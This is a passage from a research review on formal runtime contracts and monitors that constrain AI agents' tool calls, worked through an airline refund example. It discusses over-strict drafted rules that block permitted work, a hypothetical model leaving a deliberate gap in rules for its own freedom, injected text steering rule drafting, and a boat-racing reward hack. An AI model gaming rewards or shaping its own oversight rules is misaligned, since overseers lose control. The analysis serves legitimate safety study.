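The table contains no clear measure of how often the rules blocked something harmless. The usual measure is precision, the share of alarms that are justified, while recall is the share of dangerous actions that the rules catch. Wang and colleagues report a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96% for the robot rules, but their precision figure is the share of risky tasks that the rules stopped, which would normally be called recall. They calculated the 70.96% using safe tasks, but do not make clear what it measures. If it is the share of safe tasks that went ahead, the rules blocked more than a quarter of them.

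Rules written by people did better than the models' drafts in AIR and in the driving test, but no better in the Agent-C test. In AIR, the developers' rules detected about 96% of incidents with the code agent, 100% with the robot and 94% with the browser agent. They raised no false alarms on 50 safe robot tasks or 35 safe browser tasks, although the browser agent completed only eight of the 35. In the driving test, hand-written AgentSpec rules had prevented violations in all eight scenarios.

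The models' mistakes often came from the prompt. When o1 was given examples of important system files, it wrote a rule that protected only those files. When it was given the requirement "Do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results", it banned all pouring, so the robot could not water a plant. GPT-5's rules were also too narrow or too broad. One mentioned only a metal fork in a microwave and would miss other dangerous objects, while another warned so generally of microwave fires that it made false alarms more likely. The airline could have similar problems. Three examples of refused refunds on non-refundable fares might produce a rule that covers only those fares, and an instruction to "avoid improper refunds" might produce a rule that blocks all refunds.

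Other drafts were based on a misunderstanding of the situation. For traffic laws, o1 wrote rules that limited the car's speed in fog and rain only in the fast lane, and that made the car stop abruptly for any obstacle within five metres. Some of GPT-5's instructions for repairing damage were impossible to carry out, such as "restore deleted file". Xiao, Sun and Chen conclude that people need to check and correct such rules.

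Sonnet 4.5's formulas for the shop produced the same scores as the hand-written ones: 100% conformance and 42.11% of tasks completed. The model had added extra checks, which the hand-written set already covered in its formulas for other tools. But Kamath and colleagues tested the drafts with only one agent and with ordinary customers. A missing condition would not change the scores if no ordinary customer tested it.

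The results for *Environment Steering* depend on how the software responds to violations as well as on the quality of the policies. When a call breaks a policy, the software sends the agent a message identifying the failed condition and where to find an acceptable value. In one test, Summers and colleagues kept the policies fixed and changed only this response. Compared with no defence, a specific message raised task success by 6.5 percentage points, while a message that only mentioned a violation lowered it by 10.5 points. Ending the run at the first violation lowered it by 36.2 points, so most runs must have broken a policy. Some of these violations were attacks, but the study doesn't give the number of false blocks. A helpful message can hide an overly strict policy, because the agent finds another way to finish the task. With the model Kimi K2.5 on one benchmark, however, strict policies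 blocked safe actions and task success fell.

### Learning from approvals and rejections

The decisions people make while the agent is in use can also improve a contract. Suppose the airline's contract blocks any second refund request for the same booking and passes it to the staff. The staff keep approving requests where the first payment failed and rejecting the others. Their decisions show that the contract lacks an exception for failed payments.

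*AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents software that looks for such exceptions. It starts with rules written by experts and recorded runs labelled safe or unsafe. The software first collects the safe runs that the rules block and the unsafe runs that they allow. It then uses inductive logic programming, a method that searches for the simplest logical condition separating two sets of examples. It uses the predicates in that condition to build small edits to the rules, such as an added condition, an exception or an alternative. No language model drafts these edits. The software tests them on the labelled runs, keeps the best version and repeats the process. At the airline, it could discover the exception for failed payments only if a programmer had already supplied a predicate for them.

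Ma and colleagues began with AgentSpec's hand-written rules. For a code agent, the original rules missed one of 38 unsafe runs but flagged 31 safe ones, a precision of 54%. The edited rules missed none and flagged two safe runs, a precision of 96%. For a robot, the original rules raised no false alarms but missed 35 of 52 unsafe runs. The edited rules missed three and raised four false alarms.

The researchers describe these as results on runs the software had not learned from. But the robot data contained only 52 unsafe runs, and the results cover all 52. A separate test, which used 70% of the runs for learning and 30% for evaluation, is more informative. The edited code rules caught 92% of unsafe runs with 100% precision. For the robot, the rules caught 89% with 80% precision, so one alarm in five was false.

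The labels were assigned by hand to runs from two benchmarks and to harmless programs that a model had generated for the study, rather than taken from approvals in a working service. Real approvals would be less reliable. A customer would approve an improper refund to herself, and employees who see the same question all day may stop reading it. If the software learned from such decisions, it would gradually loosen the contract. The software's edits are at least easy to inspect. Ten practitioners rated how easily they could modify the rules at 4.83 out of 5, compared with 2.73 for a language model that classified runs using the same labels.

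### A medical policy in Cedar

Mondl and colleagues tested their drafting procedure on all 88 rules of the medical policy, 23 of which Hong and colleagues had coded by hand. They then replayed recorded runs of a medical records agent against the resulting Cedar rules. They present the results as evidence that automatic drafting covers much more of the policy than hand coding.

The recordings came from three versions of the agent. The first sent raw web requests, the second used tools with defined inputs, and the third added the hand-coded guardrails to those tools. A "write" is a request that adds data to the records system.

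| Tasks | Version of the agent | Runs that broke the hand-coded rules | Runs that Cedar blocked | Blocked runs among those with a write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Raw requests | 39.0% | 30.3% | 89 of 89 |
| Ordinary | Defined tools | 23.0% | 57.7% | 79 of 84 |
| Ordinary | Tools with guardrails | 0% | 55.7% | 85 of 86 |
| Adversarial | Raw requests | 78.0% | 72.0% | 34 of 34 |
| Adversarial | Defined tools | 62.0% | 82.0% | 33 of 33 |
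| Adversarial | Tools with guardrails | 0% | 85.7% | 32 of 32 |

Cedar's block rate is lower than the earlier study's violation rate in both rows for raw requests, although Mondl and colleagues write that it is consistently higher because their rules cover more of the policy. Their main results include no count of the policy rules that the Cedar version covers. They infer the wider coverage from the block rates, which is safe only if most of the blocks were justified.

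Some of the extra blocks probably reflect wider coverage. In the third version, the guardrails had already removed every violation of the 23 hand-coded rules, so Cedar's blocks there must come from other rules or from a different reading of the same ones. Twenty-nine Cedar rules blocked at least one call, including one that requires an allergy check before a prescription. But only 15 of the 29 came from the policy text. Claude Opus 4.7 had copied the other 14 from the code of Hong's tool server to make the comparison fair, so they are not evidence that a model can formalise a written policy.

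Missing approvals may explain much of the rest. One rule requires the user's confirmation before any write, and another requires the agent to restate the patient's identity first. Each fired 416 times, far more than most other rules, although only 358 runs contained a write. The equal counts suggest that both rules fired on the same calls, perhaps on every write in the recordings.

This could easily happen even if the agent did nothing wrong. Cedar evaluates each request with no memory of earlier steps, so other software must supply any record of a confirmation. If the recordings contained no confirmations, or the replay software failed to pass them on, the rule would block every write, including those a doctor had approved. Kekatos and colleagues had the same problem when they replayed runs in which no user could approve anything.

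The rules also blocked many runs that only read data, although Mondl and colleagues state that Cedar could not block such runs by design. By their figures, Cedar with the defined tools blocked 173 of the 300 ordinary runs, and only 79 of those blocked runs contained a write. The other 94 made up 44% of the 216 ordinary runs without a write. A rule on the breadth of queries fired 139 times, and a rule that stops the agent after a tool error fired 346 times. The policy may require some of these blocks, but nobody checked whether they prevented a doctor from getting an answer.

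The published figures don't distinguish justified blocks from false ones. Cedar blocked 98% of the runs with a write in the ordinary tasks and all of them in the adversarial tasks. A single rule against all writes would have blocked 100% in both. Researchers could find out how much of the result is coverage by labeling a sample of the blocked calls by hand, repeating the replay without the two rules about confirmation and identity, or running the agent live with someone who can answer its questions. Mondl and colleagues did not measure how many tasks the agent could still complete. They warn that overly strict rules lead developers to switch off protection entirely, and a hospital would have good reason to do so if its agent could record almost nothing.

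### Specifications for programs with mistakes

A model may also draft a bad contract because the examples it was given contain bad behaviour. Suppose the airline gave the model recordings in which its agent often refunded customers without checking their identity. The model might treat this as normal procedure and write a contract that allows it.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, studied the same problem in ordinary software. They collected 1,403 short C programs written by people for programming contests, of which 500 were correct and 903 gave wrong answers. A model received the problem description and one program, without being told whether the program worked, and wrote a specification with preconditions, postconditions and the intermediate statements that a proof requires. Frama-C, a verification tool for C,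 then tried to prove that the program met the specification.

If a program is wrong, a faithful specification should make the proof fail. Suppose the task is to charge a fee of 10%, up to a maximum of 50, and the program ignores the maximum. The program still satisfies the specification "the fee is never negative", which is too weak, and "the fee is 10% of the price", which copies the fault. Only a specification that includes the maximum exposes the mistake.

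A proof can also fail because the specification is itself wrong or too complicated for the tool. The researchers therefore ran each program on up to 40 test cases, with the specification as a runtime check, and recorded whether the check accepted the program's right and wrong answers. The results for the 903 incorrect programs were:

| Result | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
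| Faithful | 235 (26.0%) | 222 (24.6%) | 219 (24.3%) |
| Proof failed, but specification wrong | 156 | 103 | 109 |
| Proof succeeded, fault copied | 27 | 48 | 36 |
| Proof succeeded, specification too weak | 6 | 35 | 33 |
| Unclassifiable | 303 | 82 | 116 |
| Invalid syntax | 176 | 413 | 390 |

Each model wrote a faithful specification for about a quarter of the incorrect programs. Many of the other specifications had invalid syntax or could not be classified. Excluding these, about 55% of each model's specifications were faithful. GPT-5.5 often wrote long specifications that the automatic method couldn't handle, and some of its 303 unclassified ones may be correct. People who checked a sample of 50 specifications by GPT-5.5 judged 15 to be correct, while the automatic method had found seven.

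The definition of "faithful" was also generous. A specification qualified if the proof failed and the check rejected more than 40% of the program's wrong answers. It could reject any number of right answers, so some of the specifications in the first row may be too strong. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning mode to get concise answers. The models might have done better with reasoning, but the study doesn't show by how much.

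When an incorrect program passed, GPT-5.5 had copied the fault in 27 cases and written a specification that was too weak in six. The other two models were closer to an even split, at 48 to 35 and 36 to 33. These cases are few compared with the 903 programs, but they are the most dangerous because the tool certifies an incorrect program.

The tests on correct programs show why a specification that copies the code can look successful. GPT-5.5's specifications passed for 36.6% of the programs when it saw only the code, and 25.2% when it also saw the description. In one problem, the description defines a growing pattern of cells step by step, while the program uses the short formula 2n(n − 1) + 1. When the model saw only the code, it copied the formula, and the proof succeeded at once. When it also saw the description, it defined the pattern step by step, and the tool could not prove that this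 definition matched the formula. A developer who kept whichever draft passed would favour the one that repeats the code.

Wang, Chen and colleagues also tried to separate the requirement from the code by having the model work out the preconditions and postconditions from the description alone before it saw the program. This only raised the number of faithful specifications for incorrect programs from 676 to 680 across the three models. Further rounds of repair, with a model as judge, raised the total to 799, or 29.5%. But GPT-5.5's count fell from 256 to 251 during those rounds, and the researchers suspect that repeated feedback can push a specification towards the faulty code.

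Contracts for agents should be easier to draft than these specifications. A proof about a C program needs exact statements about every loop, and the models did worst on programs with nested loops. The refund rule requires comparing two customer numbers and checking the payment record. The 26% is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would get the refund rule right. The copying is more likely to recur with contracts, because a model that drafts one from recorded runs is also working from behaviour that may be wrong.

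### Should a model draft the contract for its own behaviour?

In AIR, GPT-5 writes the rules, performs the tasks and decides whether it has broken a rule. A critic could object that no model should draft the contract for its own behaviour.

First, a model may misunderstand a policy in the same way when it drafts the contract and when it acts. If it takes the "owner" of a booking to be anyone named on the ticket, the agent will refund a fellow passenger, the contract will allow it, and the monitor will report no violation.

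The test of Agent-C suggests that the errors a model makes in drafting rules are at least partly different from those it makes in following them. With the shop policy in its prompt and no monitor, Sonnet 4.5 broke the policy in about 7% of ordinary runs. Yet the contract it drafted from the same policy kept another agent free of violations. A model can evidently state a rule correctly and still break it during a conversation, so not every violation is a misunderstanding. The results from AIR also support this, because GPT-5's rules caught most of the incidents that its own actions had caused. Some of the 4% to 15% that the rules missed may still come from misunderstandings that affected both the rules and the actions. To measure those, researchers would have to compare drafts by the acting model with drafts by a different one, and neither study did.

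The second reason is that a model may copy existing behaviour into the contract. The study of C programs is direct evidence for this, though not for agents. The models in that study copied faults from programs that people had written, so a separate drafting model could also copy faults from work it did not produce.

The third reason is that a model might prefer loose rules because they leave it more freedom. None of the drafting studies in this section tested for this motive. Many of the drafts were too strict, including the ban on pouring and the policies that held back Kimi K2.5, but this is only weak evidence against it. The rules mostly concerned accidents and attacks, where the model had nothing obvious to gain, and a capable model that wanted more freedom might leave one useful gap and write every other rule properly.

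The usual reply is that drafting and acting can be separated. The airline could have a different model write the contract before the agent starts work, and have a manager approve it. A second model helps prevent shared misunderstandings only if it makes different mistakes. Mondl and colleagues used models from the same family to draft and to judge, but an ambiguous sentence in the policy could also mislead models from different companies. A separate model helps prevent a bias toward loose rules if it has no stake in the agent's freedom, which is less certain if it is another copy of the agent's model.

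To keep the drafting model from copying the agent's behavior into the contract, the choice of inputs matters more than the choice of model. The airline can withhold recordings of the agent and supply only the policy and the tool definitions. A similar restriction hurt results for C programs, where GPT-5.5's specifications passed for only 10.4% of the correct programs when it saw the description and the program's inputs and outputs but not the code. The airline would lose less, because a refund contract needs no proof about the agent's inner workings. But without recordings, the model could miss exceptions that nobody wrote down, such as the failed payments in the earlier example.

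The timing of the draft matters if attackers can plant text where the agent will read it. Summers and colleagues take the facts for each shopping policy only from the user's original request, so a malicious email that the agent opens later can't influence them. In AIR, the acting model writes a new rule after every incident from a record that may contain an attacker's text, and the software adds the rule automatically. The new rules can only block actions, so an attacker could not use them to loosen the contract, but a planted message might lead the model to forbid something that customers need.

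## Checking a contract against what was meant

The airline can test a draft of the refund rule before enforcing it, whether a programmer or a language model wrote the draft. The available checks compare the contract with different things, so what a pass can establish depends on the check.

| Check | Compares the contract with | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax and types | The notation and the tool definitions | The monitor can run the contract |
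| Contradictions and idle rules | The contract's own rules | Each rule makes a difference, and some calls remain possible |
| Proof that an update keeps an invariant | A second formula | The contract allows no trace that breaks that formula |
| Replay | Runs that someone has labelled acceptable or unacceptable | The contract gives the intended verdicts on those runs |
| Deliberate alteration of rules | The same runs, after someone changes a condition | The runs would expose that particular mistake |
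| Review of cases | A person's decision on each case | That person agrees with the verdicts shown |

The checks in the top two rows need no information about what the airline wants, so software can run them on any draft.

### Checks on the draft alone

A syntax and type check catches a misspelt tool name or a missing data field. The system in *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) goes further. It splits a policy in the Cedar language into small conditions, each taken from one sentence of the requirements. AutoCedar rejects a condition that compares a customer with a booking, which Cedar's own checker accepts. A solver then tests whether each condition allows at least one request, does not allow every request, and never causes a runtime error. If several conditions together allow nothing, AutoCedar removes them one at a time until it has the smallest set that still conflicts.

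This would catch the conflict between the airline's accountants and its sales team over whether a refund comes before or after the cancellation, as long as the solver looks for a trace that contains a refund.

Most faulty drafts pass such checks. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, had two leading models write Cedar policies from written requirements in a single attempt. Of GPT-6 Astra's policies, 97.87% were valid Cedar, but only 33.60% passed a full set of checks on their meaning. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 100% and 30.67%. One requirement lets finance managers issue payments only during business hours, and only for approved invoices unless the manager is on the company network. A natural draft puts the network exception in a separate rule. This draft has no contradiction or idle rule, but it lets managers on the network issue payments at night.

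### Two checks on a faulty refund rule

Suppose a model drafts the airline's rule as

G ∀b. (refund(b) → (∃c. ONCE verified(c)) ∧ ¬ONCE refund(b))

A draft contract allows a refund only if some customer has passed an identity check and the agent has not requested a refund for this booking before. The draft ignores who owns the booking, and it counts refund requests when it should count payments. It still permits some refunds and blocks others, so it passes every check that uses only the draft.

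The airline now writes an invariant that every version of the contract must keep:

G ∀b. (refund(b) → ONCE verified(owner(b)))

A solver searches for a trace that the draft allows and the invariant forbids. It finds one in which customer 15 passes an identity check and the agent then refunds R481, which belongs to customer 72. The developer changes the draft to require verified(owner(b)), and the solver finds no further counterexample.

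The draft still has its other fault, which is that it is too strict. The proof can't reveal this, because a ban on all refunds would also satisfy the invariant, but replaying recorded conversations can. The airline takes one in which the first payment failed and which its staff have labelled acceptable. The draft blocks the second request, so the developer replaces ¬ONCE refund(b) with ¬paid(b), which makes the rule correct. Replaying only acceptable conversations would have missed the stranger's refund. To catch it, the airline would have needed a recording of such an attempt, or someone to invent one.

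The airline then has three test runs: an ordinary refund, a retry after a failed payment, and a refund on a stranger's booking. The developer uses mutation testing to check whether they are enough, deleting ¬paid(b) from the contract and seeing whether any verdict changes. None does, so no test covers a second payment on the same booking, and the airline adds a test for that case.

In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) removed rules from a system that authorises tool calls. With all its rules, the system judged all 20 test scenarios correctly. It did substantially worse without the rules about risky combinations of calls and the rules that check whether a call's effects match what the task permits, so the scenarios do test those rules. However, altering a contract only tests the conditions already in it, so it can't reveal a condition that nobody wrote.

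### Solvers and proof assistants on drafted policies

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, apply the invariant check to rules against prompt injection. A language model drafts the rules from tool descriptions, harmless tasks and recorded attacks. Before an update takes effect, the solver Z3 looks for a counterexample:

∃r, v. Domain(r) ∧ P(r, v) ∧ ¬A(r, v)

Here r is a description of a proposed call, v is the verdict on it, P is the set of rules and A is a security assertion. The description is a fixed list of facts, such as whether the call sends data out and where an argument came from. Each fact has only a few possible values, so Z3 can cover every combination. The proof assumes that the facts are right, although a language model supplies some of them while the agent runs. Zhang and colleagues call the assertions "predefined" and don't say who wrote them. Administrators review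 the finished rules.

On AgentDyn, a test suite in which agents must often follow legitimate instructions from outside sources, the rules reduced the attack success rate from 3.6–11.1%, depending on the model, to at most 0.7%. DeepSeek-v4-pro, one of the agents, completed 60.0% of harmless tasks with the rules and 76.7% without them. When the researchers gave it rules developed on AgentDojo instead, no attack succeeded, but it completed only 10.0% of harmless tasks. Those rules had also passed the solver. As with the ban on refunds, an agent can easily satisfy a security assertion if it is allowed to do very little.

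AutoCedar checks for both kinds of error. Before a model writes the policy, the system calculates a floor, the set of requests the policy must allow, and a ceiling, the set it may allow at most. The policy passes if

floor ⊆ permitted requests ⊆ ceiling

For the airline, the stranger's refund would fall outside the ceiling, and the retry after a failed payment would fall inside the floor. If a draft policy fails a check, the model receives the failed check, an example request if one exists, and an instruction to tighten or loosen the policy. The model cannot change the floor or the ceiling.

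The system calculates these limits from small conditions. A model writes each condition, and a person or another model approves it. To test the system, Vatsa and colleagues built 200 cases with known correct policies. They designed the subject areas, expanded the rules with a model's help and reviewed them by hand. An ordinary program then produced the correct policies, and a model turned the rules into prose. AutoCedar's policy matched the correct one in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly.

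Three of AutoCedar's failures were runs that did not finish. In the other 19, the policy satisfied its floor and ceiling, but these limits were wrong. In 17 of those, the floor required access that the correct policy denied, so the solver enforced a policy that was too permissive. Real requirements are less explicit than the prose in these cases and may produce more such errors. The researchers have not yet evaluated the system with human reviewers.

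A mistake can also enter before anyone writes a condition. AutoCedar first defines a schema, which sets out the data that conditions may use. If the airline's schema records only that a customer has the role "owner", and not which booking they own, no condition can distinguish the owner of one booking from the owner of another. The floor, the ceiling and the policy would all have the same fault and still be consistent with each other.

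*RAISE* takes its checks on meaning from AutoCedar. GPT-5.5 worded the requirements, and AutoCedar produced the schema, the limits and a reference answer for each. The failure rates of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 therefore measure disagreement with AutoCedar's interpretation of a requirement, which may sometimes be wrong.

Zhou and colleagues used the same material to train smaller models. They first trained the models to imitate the reference answers. When every attempt at a requirement failed, they used the failed checks and the solver's counterexamples as hints for new attempts. They then trained the models to give the improved answers without hints. A model with 9 billion parameters reached 42.93% after the first stage and 46.93% after the second, and one with 27 billion reached 48.00%. Both beat the larger models, but the training and test cases came from the same process, so part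 of the gain may come from familiarity with how AutoCedar interprets requirements. More than half of the trained models' policies still failed, so an operator would have to check them.

*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) uses the proof language Lean to reduce how much people have to read. A language model turns a written policy into a formal specification, code that checks an agent's behaviour, and a proof that the code matches the specification. Lean checks the proof, so a person only has to check that the model's specification matches the policy, which the proof does not cover.

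They tested this on 114 telecom tasks from *τ²-Bench* with a small open model, Qwen3-30B, as the agent. It scored 32.17% without checks, 83.77% with the Lean checks and 87.70% with Python checks that people had validated. These scores measure how well the agent did its tasks, so they are only indirect evidence that the specification was right.

Most of the improvement also came from outside the policy. Python checks based on the policy alone raised the score only to 42.11%. Adding rules drawn from a few recorded runs raised it to 71.10%, and adding checks drawn from each user's request raised it to 87.70%. The recorded runs revealed gaps in the policy text. In one case, the policy allowed the agent to add at most 2 GB of mobile data, but the task required exactly 2 GB, so even a perfect translation of the policy, with a valid proof, would have been wrong.

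### How well people judge a formal rule

AutoCedar, ActGov and interwhen all provide for a person to approve something formal, or a description of it. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested how well people do this. Its 62 adult participants saw a simple game in which a blue player must fetch a flag and bring it home without meeting a red player. In each case they were also given a rule for blue's moves, written in a temporal logic with time limits, and had to decide whether every plan that followed the rule would win, some would lose, or no plan could follow it.

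Participants got 45% of the cases right on average. Half of the rules were valid, so someone who approved every rule unread would have averaged 50%. Participants were usually right about valid rules and wrong about rules that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped checking once they found one winning plan.

The researchers presented some rules as formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees. Participants tended to prefer the English, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between formats. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, though the 13 most familiar with these methods were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

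Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to improve on this with 55 adults and two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. Before answering, two groups had to draw three winning routes to approve a rule or one losing route to reject it. These groups spent 36 and 40 minutes on the task and scored 66% and 67%. The control group spent 20 minutes and scored 62%, which was not significantly different. The overall average was 65%. Accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid rules this time, so the tendency to approve may depend on how the experiment is set up.

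The airline's manager would have some advantages over these participants. Many participants were new to formal logic, all were new to the game, and most of the rules were longer than the refund rule. The manager, by contrast, knows what a proper refund looks like. Also, neither study tested Cedar or a similar policy language.

Other evidence suggests that readers do find things to question in more readable drafts. In *From Law to Gherkin* (2025), ten people assessed specifications that language models had written from food-safety law, in a format based on plain sentences. Of their 105 comments, 64 pointed to possible faults. Nobody had a complete list of the faults, so the number these readers missed is unknown.

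Human approval of a draft is therefore weak evidence that it matches what was meant if the draft is a formula. In the earlier study, approval was least reliable for the most dangerous drafts, those that allow what they should forbid. Translating the formula into English can't be relied on to fix this, since it made no measurable difference in that study. interwhen leaves people less to read, but they still have to read a formal specification, the kind of text the study's participants judged badly.

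Asking the manager about specific cases is more promising. The airline's software could show the manager a question such as "Customer 15 has proved her identity and wants a refund on customer 72's booking. Should the agent pay?" The manager can answer from knowledge of the business, and the software can compare the answer with what the contract allows. Hurley and colleagues suggest showing reviewers edge cases generated by software, but they did not test the idea. The cases would have to include some that the contract gets wrong. A solver can find traces that one draft allows and another forbids, or that come close to breaking a rule, but it can't identify which of them would surprise the manager.

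### The regress of checks

Every check of faithfulness compares the contract with another statement of what the airline wants: an invariant, a labelled run, a floor and ceiling, or a manager's answer. That statement can be wrong too, and checking it requires a further statement, which can also be wrong, and so on without end.

The results above follow this pattern. In AutoCedar's completed runs, every remaining error was in the limits used to check the policy. In interwhen, the code matched the specification, but the policy behind the specification was incomplete. A proof can't end the regress because it relates one text to another, so in practice someone ends it by accepting a statement without checking it further.

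The usual reply is that a check can be useful even if its standard may be wrong. Two people who make mistakes independently will rarely make the same one, so their statements will usually disagree where either is wrong. The airline then knows where to look, though not which statement is wrong.

Suppose two authors each misread 5% of a policy's clauses. If their mistakes are independent, both will misread the same clause in 0.25% of cases, and some of those errors will still be noticed because the two misreadings differ. Now suppose that half of each author's mistakes come from ambiguous sentences that mislead both in the same way. Both then misread about 2.6% of the clauses, roughly ten times as many, and nearly all of those errors go unnoticed.

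In *AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote specifications for 3,037 ordinary programming problems, each with a readable version and a version that a computer can run. Trying to prove that the two versions agreed exposed errors in 31 problems (1.0%), all of which had passed the tests and the model judges. Experts then reviewed 300 problems against their original descriptions and found errors in 21. In nine of these (3.0% of the 300), both versions contained the same misunderstanding, so a proof that they agreed could not have exposed it. The two versions were far from independent, because the same pipeline had produced both, often by rewording one into the other.

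Amster and Baker (2026), in *claimcheck*, try to keep the statements further apart by having a model that never sees the requirement translate the formal text back into English. Another model then judges whether the translation and the requirement mean the same thing. For the faulty refund rule, the translation should mention an identity check of "some customer", while the policy says "its verified owner". A translator that had read the policy might add the owner even though the formula leaves the owner out. For a similar reason, Weng and colleagues hid the code from the agent that listed expected constraints. Wang and colleagues found specifications that copied faults from the programs they were meant to check.

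Using separate authors doesn't help if they all work from the same faulty source. Ten careful people who formalised the telecom policy would all have written "at most 2 GB". Two formulas can also agree because they share a predicate. If paid(b) reads a field that changes only overnight, the contract and an invariant against double refunds will both accept a second refund on the same day. The airline needs to check the contract against separate sources, such as old refund cases that its staff decide without seeing the contract, or payment records from the bank.

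Even invariants and labelled runs can agree because both omit the same case. If a booking has two owners and nobody has considered who may claim the refund, no invariant mentions it and no labelled run contains it. In AutoCedar, a reviewer judges whether a list of permitted cases is complete. If the reviewer says it isn't, a request that the requirements neither permit nor forbid falls between the floor and the ceiling, so the policy passes whether it allows or denies the request.

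## What an incomplete contract leaves undecided, and who decides it

Suppose customers 40 and 41 share a booking, and each paid half the fare. Customer 40 proves her identity and asks for the whole refund on her own card. The people who wrote the refund policy were thinking only of bookings with one owner, so they had no intention for this case that the contract could have misstated.

The monitor still gives a verdict. The contract tests verified(owner(b)), and the function `owner` returns a single customer number from the booking record. If it returns the number of whichever of the two customers is listed first, customer 40 gets all the money when her name comes first and none when it comes second.

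A contract is incomplete if it states no requirement for some situations that can arise. For example, the airline's policy doesn't specify who may claim a shared refund, so someone has to decide. This differs from a plain error, where the airline has already settled the case and the contract gets it wrong. A developer who left out the limit of one refund per booking can find that mistake by rereading the policy.

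### Where the gaps come from

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) collects the reasons economists and legal scholars give for gaps in contracts between people. Several of these reasons apply to the airline.

Nobody foresaw the booking with two owners. Other gaps are foreseeable but too expensive to close. Suppose a partner airline cancels the second half of a trip that the customer paid for partly with air miles. The refund depends on the partner, the fare and the value of the miles. If one combination comes up twice a year and a developer would need a day to write and test a rule for it, the airline saves money by leaving the rule out and having an employee handle those two calls.

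A rule can also depend on a fact the monitor can't observe. Suppose the airline waives its cancellation fee for customers who are seriously ill, and everyone agrees on what "seriously ill" means. The trace contains only the customer's statement that she is ill, and perhaps a picture of a doctor's note. Economists call a fact non-contractible if no enforcer can verify it at a reasonable cost, even when both parties know it. The airline can require a note, but then the rule depends on the note rather than the illness.

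A monitor may have every fact and still be unable to apply a standard such as "reasonable". For example, the airline pays reasonable hotel costs after a long delay, and a customer submits a receipt for 310. Whether that is reasonable depends on the city, the hour and which rooms were left. A limit of 200 would be easy to test, but it would be a different rule, too strict during a trade fair and too generous in a small town. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about the instruction "no harmful bias", because the meanings of both "harmful" and "bias" depend on context.

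Some gaps are deliberate. People may postpone a decision until they know more, or expect a court with better information to make it later. An airline entering a new country might wait for the first months of complaints before writing rules on local taxes. A party may also avoid mentioning a gap because doing so would reveal something it knows. The payments company has little reason to disclose how often its refund calls time out.

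### The right to decide the rest

Economists compare real contracts with an ideal called the complete contingent contract. It is enforceable and sets the agent's reward for every action in every possible situation. Even simple agreements fall short of it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It states no exceptions, but the parties didn't mean to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

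A contract can't settle everything, so someone needs the authority to decide the rest. Grossman and Hart (1986) and Hart and Moore (1988) asked who should have it. In their theory, this authority comes with ownership of an asset such as a factory. People may not put money or effort into a joint project if they might later have to share the gain with whoever controls the asset. Joint profit is therefore highest when control belongs to the party whose investments, which the contract doesn't specify, matter more.

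Suppose the airline could spend 10 on better booking records, which would make refund decisions more accurate and save it 16. The payments company could spend 10 on a better refund tool, which would save it 12. Assume that whichever company has the right to decide the open cases keeps all the savings from its own investment, while the other loses half of its savings in later bargaining. Without the right, the airline would keep only 8 and the payments company only 6, so neither would invest. With it, the airline would invest and gain 6 after costs, and the payments company would invest and gain 2. The airline should therefore have the right to decide.

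The theory fits companies better than language models, because a language model receives no share of the savings and so has no investment to protect. For Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, the equivalent of "selling the firm to the agent" is rewarding an AI system for the results of the whole business instead of a single task. Fully applied, this means giving the system people's true values as its goal, which is the problem alignment researchers were already trying to solve.

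Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the ability to decide in practice. A manager who signs whatever her staff put on her desk has only formal authority, and a person who approves an agent's calls can end up in the same position.

Some conditions may be better left out even when they are easy to check. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) showed that a strong reward for a measurable task can draw effort away from tasks that nobody can measure. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for instance, may spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving. A monitor that only blocks calls doesn't reward the agent, so this argument applies to runtime contracts mainly when an operator uses recorded violations to train the agent or choose between agents.

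### From reward functions to runtime conditions

Developers train an AI system with a reward function, which assigns a score to each action in each situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons that contracts are. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such failures "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

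"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" gives the example of a robot that has learned to carry boxes across an empty room. One day a vase of water stands in its path. The robot is rewarded only for carrying boxes, so it ignores the vase. A human worker whose contract also covers only boxes would walk around the vase, because she knows she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. Lawyers call an unwritten requirement like avoiding the vase an implied term, and courts and custom supply many of them.

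Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems need a similar ability to predict what a community would condemn. They reject building in one community's values, because the right action changes if the boxes contain urgent medical equipment or the vase is sacred.

Part of this argument also applies to runtime contracts. A monitor returns a verdict even in cases nobody considered, just as a reward function returns a score, so neither output shows where the specification has gaps.

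But the gaps have different effects, because training pushes a system towards whatever the reward function fails to penalise, whereas a runtime condition only removes options. Where a condition leaves a choice open, the agent's behaviour depends on how developers trained the model, and a language model has learned many human norms from text. A current model with the same job would probably avoid the vase even if no condition mentioned it. Its knowledge of norms is uneven, though. Stanczak and colleagues describe a model that might suggest an evening at a bar in a region where alcohol is prohibited.

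Runtime contracts are also easier to repair than reward functions. Developers who correct a reward function have to retrain the system, but the airline can change a condition overnight or have the monitor pause a call and refer it to a person. But people respect implied terms partly because they can lose money or their reputation, and an agent can lose neither. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that such penalties are hard to transfer to AI. If the airline's agent violates an implied term, the airline bears the penalty.

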